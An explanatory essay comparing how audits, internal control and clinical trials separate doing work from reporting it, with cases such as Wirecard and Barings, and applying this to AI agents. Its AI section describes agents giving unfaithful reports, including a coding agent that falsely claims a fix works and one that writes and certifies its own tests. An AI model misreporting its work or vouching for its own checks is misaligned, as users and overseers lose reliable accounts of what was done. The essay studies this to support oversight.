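# Separating the doing of work from the reporting of it: audits, internal control, clinical trials and AI agents

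## What do accountability systems separate when they separate doing from reporting?

People often rely on reports of work they did not see. Shareholders read a company's annual accounts, a head office reads what a branch paid out last month, and a drug regulator reads how patients fared on a new medicine. Whoever did the work (the performer) usually knows it best and so is the natural one to ask. But the performer may gain from a flattering report, or may have made a mistake without noticing. Financial auditing, internal control and clinical trials all address this problem by dividing the work and the reporting of it among several people. Companies now give whole tasks to AI systems that also report the results themselves, and several writers in 2026 have called for the same division with these systems.

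### Four activities

Suppose someone pays the bills at a small firm. Her work is sending money to suppliers. She enters each payment in the ledger as she makes it, and these entries are a record of the work. At the end of the month, somebody checks the ledger against the bank statement. Somebody also gives the owner a report, which is an account of what the firm spent, written for a reader who will rely on it.

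If the same person pays the bills, records the payments, checks the ledger against the bank statement and reports to the owner, the owner learns nothing except through her. If she accidentally pays a bill twice, the mistake can go unnoticed because only she is in a position to catch it. She can also hide a theft by paying herself, recording the payment under a supplier's name, declaring that the ledger and bank statement agree, and reporting an ordinary month.

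Splitting the activities helps, but how much depends on where they are divided. If the owner gives only the reporting to a colleague, who works from the bookkeeper's ledger, the colleague will unknowingly repeat the false entry in an honest report. If the colleague instead compares the ledger with the bank statement, the comparison will reveal the theft, because the bank produced the statement without the bookkeeper's involvement.

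An audit assigns only the checking to someone outside the company. The company's own people run the business, keep the ledgers and write the accounts, and the auditor then tests those accounts and gives an opinion on them.

Internal control, the set of rules an organisation uses to guard against error and fraud, makes the separation earlier, between doing and recording. One person handles the money, another keeps the ledger, and a third compares the two. All three may work for the same firm.

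In a clinical trial, the doctors who treat the patients (the investigators) also record what happens to them, so doing and recording are largely combined. Other people do much of the checking and judging. Monitors compare the investigators' forms with the hospital's files, and in many trials the people who judge whether a patient improved do not know which treatment the patient received. Large trials often add a committee of outsiders who look at the results while the trial is running.

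Accountability systems often rely on records and statements from the people who do the work. Managers write the accounts that auditors test, clerks explain their entries when a figure fails to match, and clinical investigators fill in the case forms that trial statisticians use. Auditing standards even require managers to put certain statements in writing, and treat them as evidence, though never as enough by themselves. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, a blog essay on AI agents in companies, therefore overstates the separation when it concludes from financial audit, police evidence, flight recorders and drug manufacturing that "self-reporting is not evidence; it's a claim". *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) makes the broader historical claim that wherever the truth of a record matters in law, science or commerce, an independent party who was present writes it, which is wrong about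 ordinary bookkeeping and laboratory notebooks.

So none of the three throws the performer's account away. What they refuse is to rely on that account alone.

### Assertion and attestation

Auditors distinguish between assertions and attestations. An assertion is the performer's own claim about its work, made before anyone has checked it, such as "these accounts include every payment we made in March". An attestation is a statement by someone other than the performer about whether the assertion is true. By definition, nobody can attest to their own work, but this doesn't establish how much weight an assertion deserves or how much an attestation adds.

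The second depends heavily on the evidence the attester had. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes the usual institutional pattern, in which a licensing body, a records system and a testing service each verify one precondition using their own evidence. In this pattern, no single party's attestation is enough, and the decision-maker weighs the attestations without producing any of them.

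Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works out what a checkable assertion looks like. The starting point is the assurance engagement, a job in which a practitioner tests somebody's statement on behalf of the people who will rely on it. Before taking the job, the practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the statement, and whether anyone can obtain the evidence that a conclusion would need. Zhao turns this into four things to settle before anybody opens a record:

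- the policy, including its version, that the work had to follow
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would decide the matter, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict

The writers are on the list because a record deserves trust only in view of who wrote it and who could have changed it.

Zhao's worked example is an invented firm that uses an AI system to email documents and tells its customers that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that claim, because it gives no period and doesn't define approval. Zhao replaces it with a narrower one, that every email with an attachment that the system sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission that a signed-in person had approved beforehand for that recipient and that attachment. The AI system, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway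 that carries all external mail each write a log that bears on this claim.

For one email, all three records agree. For another, the gateway shows that the email went out, but the system's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The permission server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it. That one email is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. An auditor who had only the system's own log might well have mistaken the confirmation for an approval. For a further email, the firm has lost the permission server's log, and Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", which seems right.

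One authenticated exception can disprove the claim that every email met the policy, but supporting the claim takes evidence that the records captured every email in question and that each one met the policy. Auditors make a related distinction between occurrence (the events in the record did happen) and completeness (every event that happened is in the record). An account can do well on occurrence and badly on completeness, since all its sentences may be true while it omits the one thing the reader needed to know.

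### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, commands and web pages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which could compare products in a web browser and buy them. *The Unattested Agent*, an earlier essay on the same blog as *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*, describes agents inside companies that read files, write code, send emails and query databases, in sequences that no human explicitly authorises.

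The model only produces text. Software around it, called the scaffold, picks out a request such as "run this command", runs the command, and returns the result to the model as more text. Each request is a tool call. The model then writes another request based on the result, and this may repeat dozens of times before it writes a closing message to the user.

After an AI agent finishes a task, someone can look at three things: the execution log, which stores the sequence of tool calls and their results; whatever the agent changed in the world, which in programming means mostly files; and the closing message, which is the agent's report.

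Writers disagree about whose record the log is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, stress that the scaffold records the calls as they happen, and that the agent writes the report but not the log. Zhao lists the agent as the writer of its own log. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* counts even the platform's log as self-report, because it treats the platform as part of the system that acts. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one counts only the model as the performer, or the model and everything its operator runs.

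In practice, many readers never read the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task, come back to a report, and use it to decide what to accept and what to investigate. The reader may also be another agent that continues the work in a new session and relies on what earlier sessions wrote down. Length is much of the reason. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, they note, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Still, a developer who reads only the report sees only what the agent that did the work chose to include. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich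 also cite interviews with seventeen developers, whose oversight consisted of spot checks and rules of thumb. All of this evidence comes from programming, where the log and the changed files are at least available to anyone with time to read them.

A case from Yang and colleagues shows three of the four activities. A user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reviewed its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment line. The agent had changed the code, and a reader could have confirmed the edit in the log, but its claim about what the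 edit achieved was false. Nobody checked that claim until the user did so by accident, while trying to use the program.

The arrangement is worse when an agent also checks its own work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, considers an agent that writes a change to a program, writes the tests for it, summarises the results and certifies that the tests suffice. The paper calls this "a polished form of self-attestation". It is like having the person who pays the bills also prepare the bank statement. The paper proposes a fairly mild remedy. Whatever evaluates a claim should be independent "to the extent possible" of the process that produced it, for instance a set of existing tests that the agent did not modify. The separation should grow stricter as the stakes rise.

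All of this concerns single tasks, where an agent finishes the work and writes a message, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on that message. "AI audit" often refers to a much broader exercise, in which outsiders examine a developer's governance or test its models before release. A company could pass such an audit even if its agent reports to a user that a broken program works.

### Two opposing claims

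The strongest position in the current debate is that an agent's word about its own work is worth nothing as evidence. *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* states the rule: "The entity that acts cannot be the entity that attests." On this view, more logging does not help, because the problem arises when the acting system generates the log, and secure storage protects the log only after that. The essay also contrasts agents with employees, who leave traces in door-badge logs, email records and other systems, most of which they do not control. An agent can make ten tool calls in two seconds through one platform, and that platform's log may be the only trace.

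Figuera calls the actor "not a reliable narrator of its own actions" because, when an agent is faulty or an attacker has taken it over, the same code that misbehaves also writes the trace. Figuera therefore wants the services an agent calls to sign a record of what they received, but concedes that an agent calling no services would leave no such record.

These are good reasons for wanting a second source, but they do not show that the first is worthless. The point about collapsed traces also holds only for some set-ups. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway and the permission server both kept records that the agent did not write. The energy company Enron, which the essay cites as a warning against companies that certify themselves, had an outside auditor, but this formal separation did not prevent its accounting fraud.

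The opposing claim is that developers can train a model to report honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained a model to admit, when asked, that it had answered simple questions wrongly. The model then also admitted, when questioned, to hidden objectives that the experimenters had told it to conceal, although this was very different from its training examples. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested a range of methods in settings where models lie. The most effective were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples against deception. In its published guidelines for its Claude models, Anthropic states the aim that Claude should make clear when it does less than the user asked, and not imply that it did its best.

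If such training worked perfectly, it would remove lies, but it is much less clear that it would remove mistakes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model admitted to an instruction it had in front of it, and its admissions did not depend on whether it had managed to carry the instruction out. The agent with the database had no such text to disclose. Nothing in the case suggests that it lied, and an entirely honest agent that had overlooked the same comment lines could have written the same sentence. Honesty might still have helped a little if it had led the agent to distinguish "I changed the code" from "I saw the program work", because the user would then have known to restart the server before believing the rest.

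## Why does a company not certify its own accounts?

An honest company cannot prove its honesty by publishing its own accounts, because a company that falsifies most of its figures could publish identical accounts. Companies therefore came to pay outsiders for an opinion on their accounts, many of them before any law required it.

### Why an honest company pays for an outside opinion

The argument for an audit is that managers know more about their company than its owners and lenders do, and have a motive to mislead them. Accounts that make the company look good can raise managers' bonuses, help them keep their jobs and make borrowing cheaper. Owners and lenders know this, so they will discount accounts they cannot check.

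Suppose two companies want to sell their shares. One is worth €100 million and the other €60 million, but only their managers know which is which, and both publish accounts showing a value of €100 million. Investors who cannot tell them apart will pay about €80 million for either, so the better company sells for €20 million less than it is worth. It cannot fix this by insisting that its accounts are honest, because the worse company can say the same.

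Now suppose the better company spends €1 million on an auditor whom investors trust to tell the two companies apart. It sells for €100 million, which leaves it €19 million better off than without the audit. The worse company can't get the same opinion, and its price falls to €60 million because investors now treat a missing audit as a bad sign. Even a middling company then has a reason to buy an audit, so that investors don't mistake it for the worst.

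The auditor in this example found no wrongdoing. The better company's accounts were already true, and it paid for the audit to make them credible. Investors discount a company's unaudited accounts because the company has a conflict of interest in reporting on itself, but a company that pays to remove the discount may have done nothing wrong.

Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, argue that managers who sell shares to outsiders have a reason to submit to an audit voluntarily, because outsiders would otherwise pay less for the shares. They trace audits back to English merchant guilds and early trading companies, well before governments regulated the profession. This history doesn't prove that credibility was the motive, since guild members may simply have distrusted their treasurer, but it is evidence against the idea that audits exist only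 because the law requires them.

Using one auditor is also more practical. A company with ten thousand shareholders could hardly let each of them inspect its books, and few would bother, since each would bear the full cost of an inspection but receive only a tiny share of the benefit.

The example assumed that investors trust the auditor to tell the difference, but earning that trust is most of the difficulty. If investors suspect the auditor of signing whatever the company produces, the price goes back to €80 million and the company has wasted the audit fee. So it matters what evidence the auditor looked at and what the auditor stood to gain or lose from its conclusion.

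### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Its rules on evidence, *AS 1105*, start from what managers assert, sometimes only implicitly, when they present accounts as fair: that the assets exist, that the company has rights to them, that nothing is missing, that the values are right and that the descriptions are proper. Auditors have to distinguish these assertions because evidence for one can be useless for another. Counting the boxes in a warehouse helps to show that the stock exists, but not that the company owns it.

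Auditors then weigh each piece of evidence partly by where it came from. As a general matter, the PCAOB ranks

- a knowledgeable source independent of the company above the company's own internal sources
- evidence that the auditor obtained directly above evidence that reached the auditor indirectly
- original documents above photocopies and scans
- information from a company with effective internal controls above information from a company without them

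Most of this depends on who could have changed the evidence before the auditor saw it. The word "knowledgeable" also matters, because an outsider's independence adds nothing if they don't know what is in the account.

Auditors constantly question people at the company, and this is a legitimate procedure, but the PCAOB does not accept the answers as sufficient on their own. An auditor also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so thirty screenshots from the finance director are not much better than one.

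The ranking is harder to apply to electronic documents. Suppose the finance director emails the auditor a bank statement as a PDF. The bank wrote it, which suggests a good external source, but it came through the people whose claim it supports, and a digit in a PDF is easy to change. In this situation, the PCAOB says the auditor should find out where the company got the document and what the company did with it before passing it on. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that are supposed to prevent this. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts at authenticating documents, which is one more reason to get them directly from the source when possible.

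### Confirming a bank balance

To check a company's bank balance at the source, auditors write to the bank. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out the procedure and applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Under a provision that the PCAOB describes as new, auditors should either obtain a confirmation of cash held by third parties or look directly at information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains.

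Say a company reports €12 million in an account at a bank. The auditor would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The auditor decides who would know the balance, which for an ordinary account is the bank. Anything the auditor has learned about the bank's willingness to answer, or its freedom from bias towards the company, bears on this choice.
2. The auditor writes a request. It can state the €12 million and ask the bank to agree, or leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give more reliable evidence, although fewer recipients go to the trouble of answering it.
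3. The auditor checks the address and sends the request straight to the bank, without passing it through the company.
4. The bank replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the bank to send it again, and has no confirmation until a direct reply arrives.
5. The auditor looks for signs that somebody intercepted or altered the reply, such as an unexpected email address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request.
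6. The auditor compares the two figures. If the bank reports €2 million, the auditor has to work out whether the accounts are wrong, the company's controls have failed, or both.

If the bank refuses to answer, or answers only by telephone, the auditor must check the balance another way, for example by viewing it directly on the bank's secure website.

Nearly all of the procedure serves to keep the company from handling the auditor's request or the bank's reply. The reply doesn't cover an account at another bank that the company never mentioned, so a confirmation is usually much better evidence that money exists than that the company's accounts are complete. The same bank may also have lent the company €11 million of the €12 million, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider asking about loans and guarantees as well.

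### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited for about a decade. It filed for insolvency in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. A trustee in Singapore had supposedly held much of the money for Wirecard in escrow accounts. Wirecard said it used the accounts to settle balances with partners that did business for it in Asian countries where it had no licence.

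People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that between 2016 and 2018 EY never checked directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the money was meant to be. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, according to the report, which the Irish Times carried as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

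Court documents from a criminal trial in Singapore, reported in *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025), show how the false confirmations were made. On 23 February 2016 the trustee, a director of the small firm Citadelle, received a request from EY to confirm all balances that Citadelle held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. In March, Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, sent him draft wording for the reply. The trustee put this wording into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead and emailed them to EY on 29 March. EY acknowledged them the same day. The letters confirmed balances ranging from €30 million to more than €66 million in three accounts, but Citadelle held none of the money. In September 2025 a judge convicted the trustee over 13 such letters, which covered nearly €1.1 billion across three financial years.

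These three letters would have passed some of the tests above, because they came from outside the company and went directly to the auditor. EY's mistake was to accept confirmation from the trustee instead of the bank. If the money had existed, the bank's ledger would have shown it, and the trustee could only have passed on what the bank told him. The trustee was also a poor witness because his firm provided secretarial services to 30 companies owned by a man whom the court documents describe as Marsalek's long-time friend and business partner. The same judge convicted that man of helping with five of the letters.

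According to The Irish Times (2023), a statement by the trustee nearly exposed the arrangement at the start, in March 2016, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had coordinated poorly. Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and the trustee then assured EY that he did have the cash. His assurance was weak evidence, since his own statement had raised the doubt. EY might have settled the question by writing to OCBC.

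EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. Those laws would probably not help it under the American standard, though that standard didn't apply to EY's audit in Germany and came into force years later. If a bank refused to answer, the auditor would have to find other evidence, and screenshots from the company would be a weak substitute for the bank's answer.

The criminal trial of Wirecard's managers in Munich is still going on, with a verdict planned for 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.ch's *Wirecard* (2026). The former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies any involvement, while a co-defendant who ran the Dubai business has largely confirmed the charges.

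### Threats to an auditor's independence

Auditors have ties of their own. The company under audit usually selects them, pays them and can replace them. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many countries follow, sorts the dangers into five threats:

- self-interest, where the auditor has something to gain or lose, such as shares in the company or a large fee
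- self-review, where the auditor has to judge work that the auditor or a colleague did, such as a valuation the same firm prepared
- advocacy, where the auditor promotes the company's position, for example in a dispute with the tax authorities
- familiarity, where a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the managers or too ready to accept their work
- intimidation, where pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively, as when managers threaten to hire another firm

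When a threat to the auditor's independence is serious, the auditor must remove its cause, apply safeguards such as a review by an uninvolved colleague, or give up the engagement.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers much of the same ground with a shorter list of principles. It considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor and the company a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor audit its own work, makes the auditor act as a manager or employee of the company, or makes the auditor an advocate for the company. These principles are mostly about the auditor's position. The SEC also asks whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment, because investors will still discount the accounts if they don't believe the auditor, however honest the auditor is.

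Self-review is the only one of the five threats that can arise without any reason to favour the company. An accountant who valued a building wrongly last month, and has nothing to gain from the error, may still check the valuation using the same mistaken assumption and conclude that it is correct.

Neither body forbids the audited company from paying its auditor, although the fee is the most obvious conflict of interest. IESBA acknowledges that a fee the company negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat. The rules do limit what else an auditor may sell to the company and who may own its shares.

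### Does the fee bias honest auditors?

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that a client's fee can bias even an honest auditor. On their account, few auditors decide to lie. In a process they call moral seduction, pressures to see things the client's way accumulate gradually, and most professionals do not notice the effect on their conclusions.

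Accounting leaves plenty of room for unconscious bias. Somebody has to estimate how many customers will never pay their bills, or how long a machine will last, and a range of estimates is defensible. An auditor who would rather not quarrel with a client can accept the convenient end of the range in good faith. If the figure drifts a little further the next year, challenging it would mean admitting that last year's opinion was too generous. If this is right, rules against deliberate falsification and appeals to integrity both miss much of the problem, because the auditor sincerely believes the biased judgment. The remedy would be to remove the auditor's interest in keeping the client happy.

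Defenders of the present system answer that the need to protect their reputation keeps auditors in check. A large audit firm has thousands of clients, who pay largely for its name, so helping one of them deceive investors puts the fees from all the others at risk. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its clients and effectively ceased to exist in 2002. On this view, a firm has strong reason to guard against conscious or unconscious bias among its staff, and can do so by requiring second reviews and rotating partners.

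I find it hard to read Andersen's end as simply reassuring.

### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor's reputation can suffer only for errors that come to light, and Andersen lost its reputation only after Enron's investors had lost their money. Investors may value a strict auditor, but if the company does the hiring, a reputation for leniency can win the auditor more business.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of changing who hires and pays pollution auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, for which auditors visited three times and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The safeguards were strict on paper: the regulator had to recertify audit teams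 every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues left about half under the existing system and changed four things for the others:

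- they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor
- they paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool
- they sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks
- in the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors and as little as 35,000 for the least accurate quarter

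Near the end of the study, the researchers also had the same colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reports with measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne dust, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the repeat readings. They even recorded some very clean plants as just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down such a figure than to take and document a proper sample. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

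The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. But auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% on re-measurement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting better auditors.

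Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of this reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest measures for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system inflate the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

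The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system received all four. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but that step was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and even with them, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable unless auditors were randomly assigned. They also warn that two years may be too short for collusion to appear between auditors and the people who repeat their measurements.

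Duflo and colleagues present the experiment partly as a test of earlier work by Bazerman and others, who had argued that auditors with deep ties to a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The result is encouraging, because auditors could report accurately once their incentives changed. But inventing a reading is cruder than leaning towards a convenient estimate, so the Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about dishonest auditors than about honest ones who are biased without noticing.

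It is also unclear how well the remedy would work for company accounts. Another team can measure a chimney again ten days later, but no one can measure now whether a customer will pay next year. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might have to last longer than a year. They also think that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but doubt that it is enough without a regulator. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

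### How often do company audits fall short?

PCAOB inspectors review a selection of finished audits, which is the nearest thing American financial auditing has to repeat measurement. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms had much higher rates, 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton.

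A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed the opinion without gathering enough suitable evidence to support it, not that the accounts were wrong. An audit is deficient if the auditor never asks the bank to confirm the company's balance, even if all the money is there. The rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. A low rate also doesn't measure how many frauds auditors missed.

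Comparisons over time are risky as well, because the rate can fall when audits improve or when inspectors become more lenient. According to Thomson Reuters, the four largest firms had a rate of only 12% in 2020, so most of the fall since 2023 reverses an earlier rise. EY credits its latest result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. It calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17%, and points out that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The audit firms can also contest draft findings before publication, and the four reports have dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

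The author admits that any explanation is speculative, since the law keeps the drafts and the objections confidential. But it is reasonable to suspect, as investors do of auditors, that a checker may go easy on the people it checks if somebody with power over it would prefer that. The firms are free to disclose the drafts to the audit committees of client companies, and the author suggests that those committees ask what changed before publication.

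## Why may the person who handles an asset not keep its records?

An outside auditor usually arrives after a company has spent the money, and tests only a sample of its payments. Day to day, the company has to rely on its own staff to catch thefts and mistakes, even though they share an employer and some may be friends. Internal control therefore splits each transaction between at least two employees.

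### Four duties

Accountants usually keep four duties apart:

- authorising a transaction, which means deciding that it should happen
- holding the asset, such as cash, stock or access to the bank account
- recording the transaction
- reconciling, which means comparing the record with the asset itself or with somebody else's record of it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, uses nearly the same list. The 2025 edition of its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, better known as the Green Book, tells agencies to divide up authorising, recording and reviewing transactions and handling the related assets, so that nobody controls all the key parts of a transaction.

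Suppose a printing firm receives an invoice for €4,000 of paper. The purchasing manager checks that the firm ordered and received the paper, and approves the payment. The cashier, who has access to the bank account, sends the money. The bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger. At the end of the month, a fourth colleague gets a statement from the bank, compares it with the ledger and asks about anything that doesn't match.

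Now give two of these duties to one person and leave the other two where they were.

| One person is | What she could do | What might still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| authorising and holding | approve an invoice from a company she invented, and pay it into an account she controls | the bookkeeper asks for a delivery note |
| holding and recording | send the €4,000 to herself and enter it as a payment to the supplier | the colleague compares the names on the bank statement as well as the amounts, or the supplier complains |
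| holding and reconciling | send herself an extra €4,000, then declare that the ledger and the bank statement agree | anyone else reads the bank statement |
| authorising and recording | approve the same invoice twice by mistake, then book the second payment as a different purchase to avoid embarrassment | a stock count comes up short |
| authorising and reconciling | approve €40,000 instead of €4,000, then accept the payment at the end of the month because it matches her own approval | the bookkeeper looks at the invoice |
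| recording and reconciling | enter €400 instead of €4,000, then make the totals agree by inventing a bank charge | somebody asks the bank about the charge |

The first three combinations are the most dangerous, because one person can take the money directly. The others mostly let someone hide mistakes, but they can also allow fraud. For example, a manager who approves and records purchases could secretly own the supplier, and the cashier would send her the money in good faith.

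With the invented company, the ledger and the bank statement agree because the firm did send it €4,000. The missing paper is the only sign of the theft. Reconciling therefore helps only if the comparison includes something the thief could not arrange.

A storekeeper who also keeps the stock list can take ten boxes home and cross them off, and the next count will match the list. If a colleague keeps the list, the storekeeper can still take the boxes, but the count will be ten short.

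### What the separation removes

The rule removes one person's ability both to commit a wrong and to hide it, without assuming that the storekeeper is dishonest. Once the duties are split, a thief either needs a willing accomplice or leaves a mismatch that somebody can find. Two duties are incompatible if holding both would let one person commit a wrong and hide it.

Splitting the storekeeper's job leaves him with the same reasons to steal, whereas the rules on auditors' independence mostly try to remove reasons for favouring the client. It also spares the employer from having to judge his character, which helps because background checks would miss most thieves. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026),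 which covers 2,402 cases, 88% of the perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge before.

The ACFE's cases also support the emphasis on hiding, since the perpetrator tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of them. The most common method was creating false paper documents, at 39%, while 7% of cases involved forced or altered account reconciliations. A false invoice can fool an honest bookkeeper, so giving the ledger to somebody else doesn't help much unless that person can also check the documents.

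Having colleagues keep the records also helps an honest storekeeper. His miscounts are more likely to come to light, and the records may clear him if boxes go missing.

### Barings

Banks apply the same rule to trading. A trader makes deals, and a separate department, the back office, confirms each deal with the other party and records it. This makes it hard for a trader to leave a loss out of the books.

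Nick Leeson did both jobs at the Singapore futures business of Barings, then Britain's oldest merchant bank. He joined in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and also ran the back office. The bank collapsed in February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised them in a statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

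Leeson began hiding losses from unauthorised trades almost as soon as he arrived. The losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and they reached £827 million after the collapse. Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but the bank did not act. Its outside auditor in Singapore nevertheless called the controls there satisfactory that year.

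Clarke said only that the double role made Leeson's deception easier, and the rest of the statement suggests that other failures helped too. Most of the money to fund the losses came from London, where managers sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. They seem to have believed that they were lending it to clients, but they did not ask why they were lending more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, or why supposedly riskless trades were so profitable.

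Barings failed to separate trading from recording, and it also failed to reconcile the funding requests with the trades. According to Clarke, anyone in London who had compared them should have discovered that the information from Singapore was meaningless. A proper reconciliation might well have saved the bank even with Leeson in both jobs. It is harder to say whether taking the back office away from him would have been enough if staff in London had still asked no questions.

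The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles prevented it from obtaining some documents in Singapore. Leeson declined to co-operate, and his solicitors called parts of the report inaccurate without giving details. But because he controlled both the trades and the paperwork, he would not have needed an accomplice.

### Dixon

Rita Crundwell was the comptroller of Dixon, an Illinois city of about 16,000 people. She stole roughly $53.7 million from it between 1990 and 2012, and in 2013 a federal judge sentenced her to more than nineteen years in prison.

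According to federal prosecutors, she opened a bank account in 1990 under a name that made it look like the city's, and used it for herself. She moved public money into a genuine city account, wrote cheques from it to "Treasurer", and deposited them in the secret account. She made up invoices from the State of Illinois to explain the cheques to auditors. When the city ran short of money, she told officials that the state was late with its payments.

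Crundwell could move the money, record where it went and produce the documents that supported the record. The auditors looked for supporting documents, but the ones they found came from her. The PCAOB's advice on documents that pass through the audited party fits this case almost exactly. If the auditors had written to the state about one of the invoices, that would probably have ended the scheme. Writing to the bank about the accounts on the city's books would have been less useful, because the secret account was not on those books.

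The city clerk discovered the fraud in 2011, when Crundwell was away on a long holiday. The clerk asked the bank for statements of all the city's accounts, and one was for an account she had never heard of. Noticing this took no special skill in accounting, but for two decades nobody except Crundwell had been in a position to check the statements.

Some employers make staff take holidays or rotate their jobs, because a fraud that needs daily attention may be exposed when somebody else does the work for two weeks. Only 24% of the organisations in the ACFE's cases from the United States and Canada had such a rule. When the fraudster refused to take holidays, the median loss was $250,000, compared with $104,000 overall.

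### The same rule in computer systems

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought a general form of the rule into computer security and called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs one key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their example was a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's.

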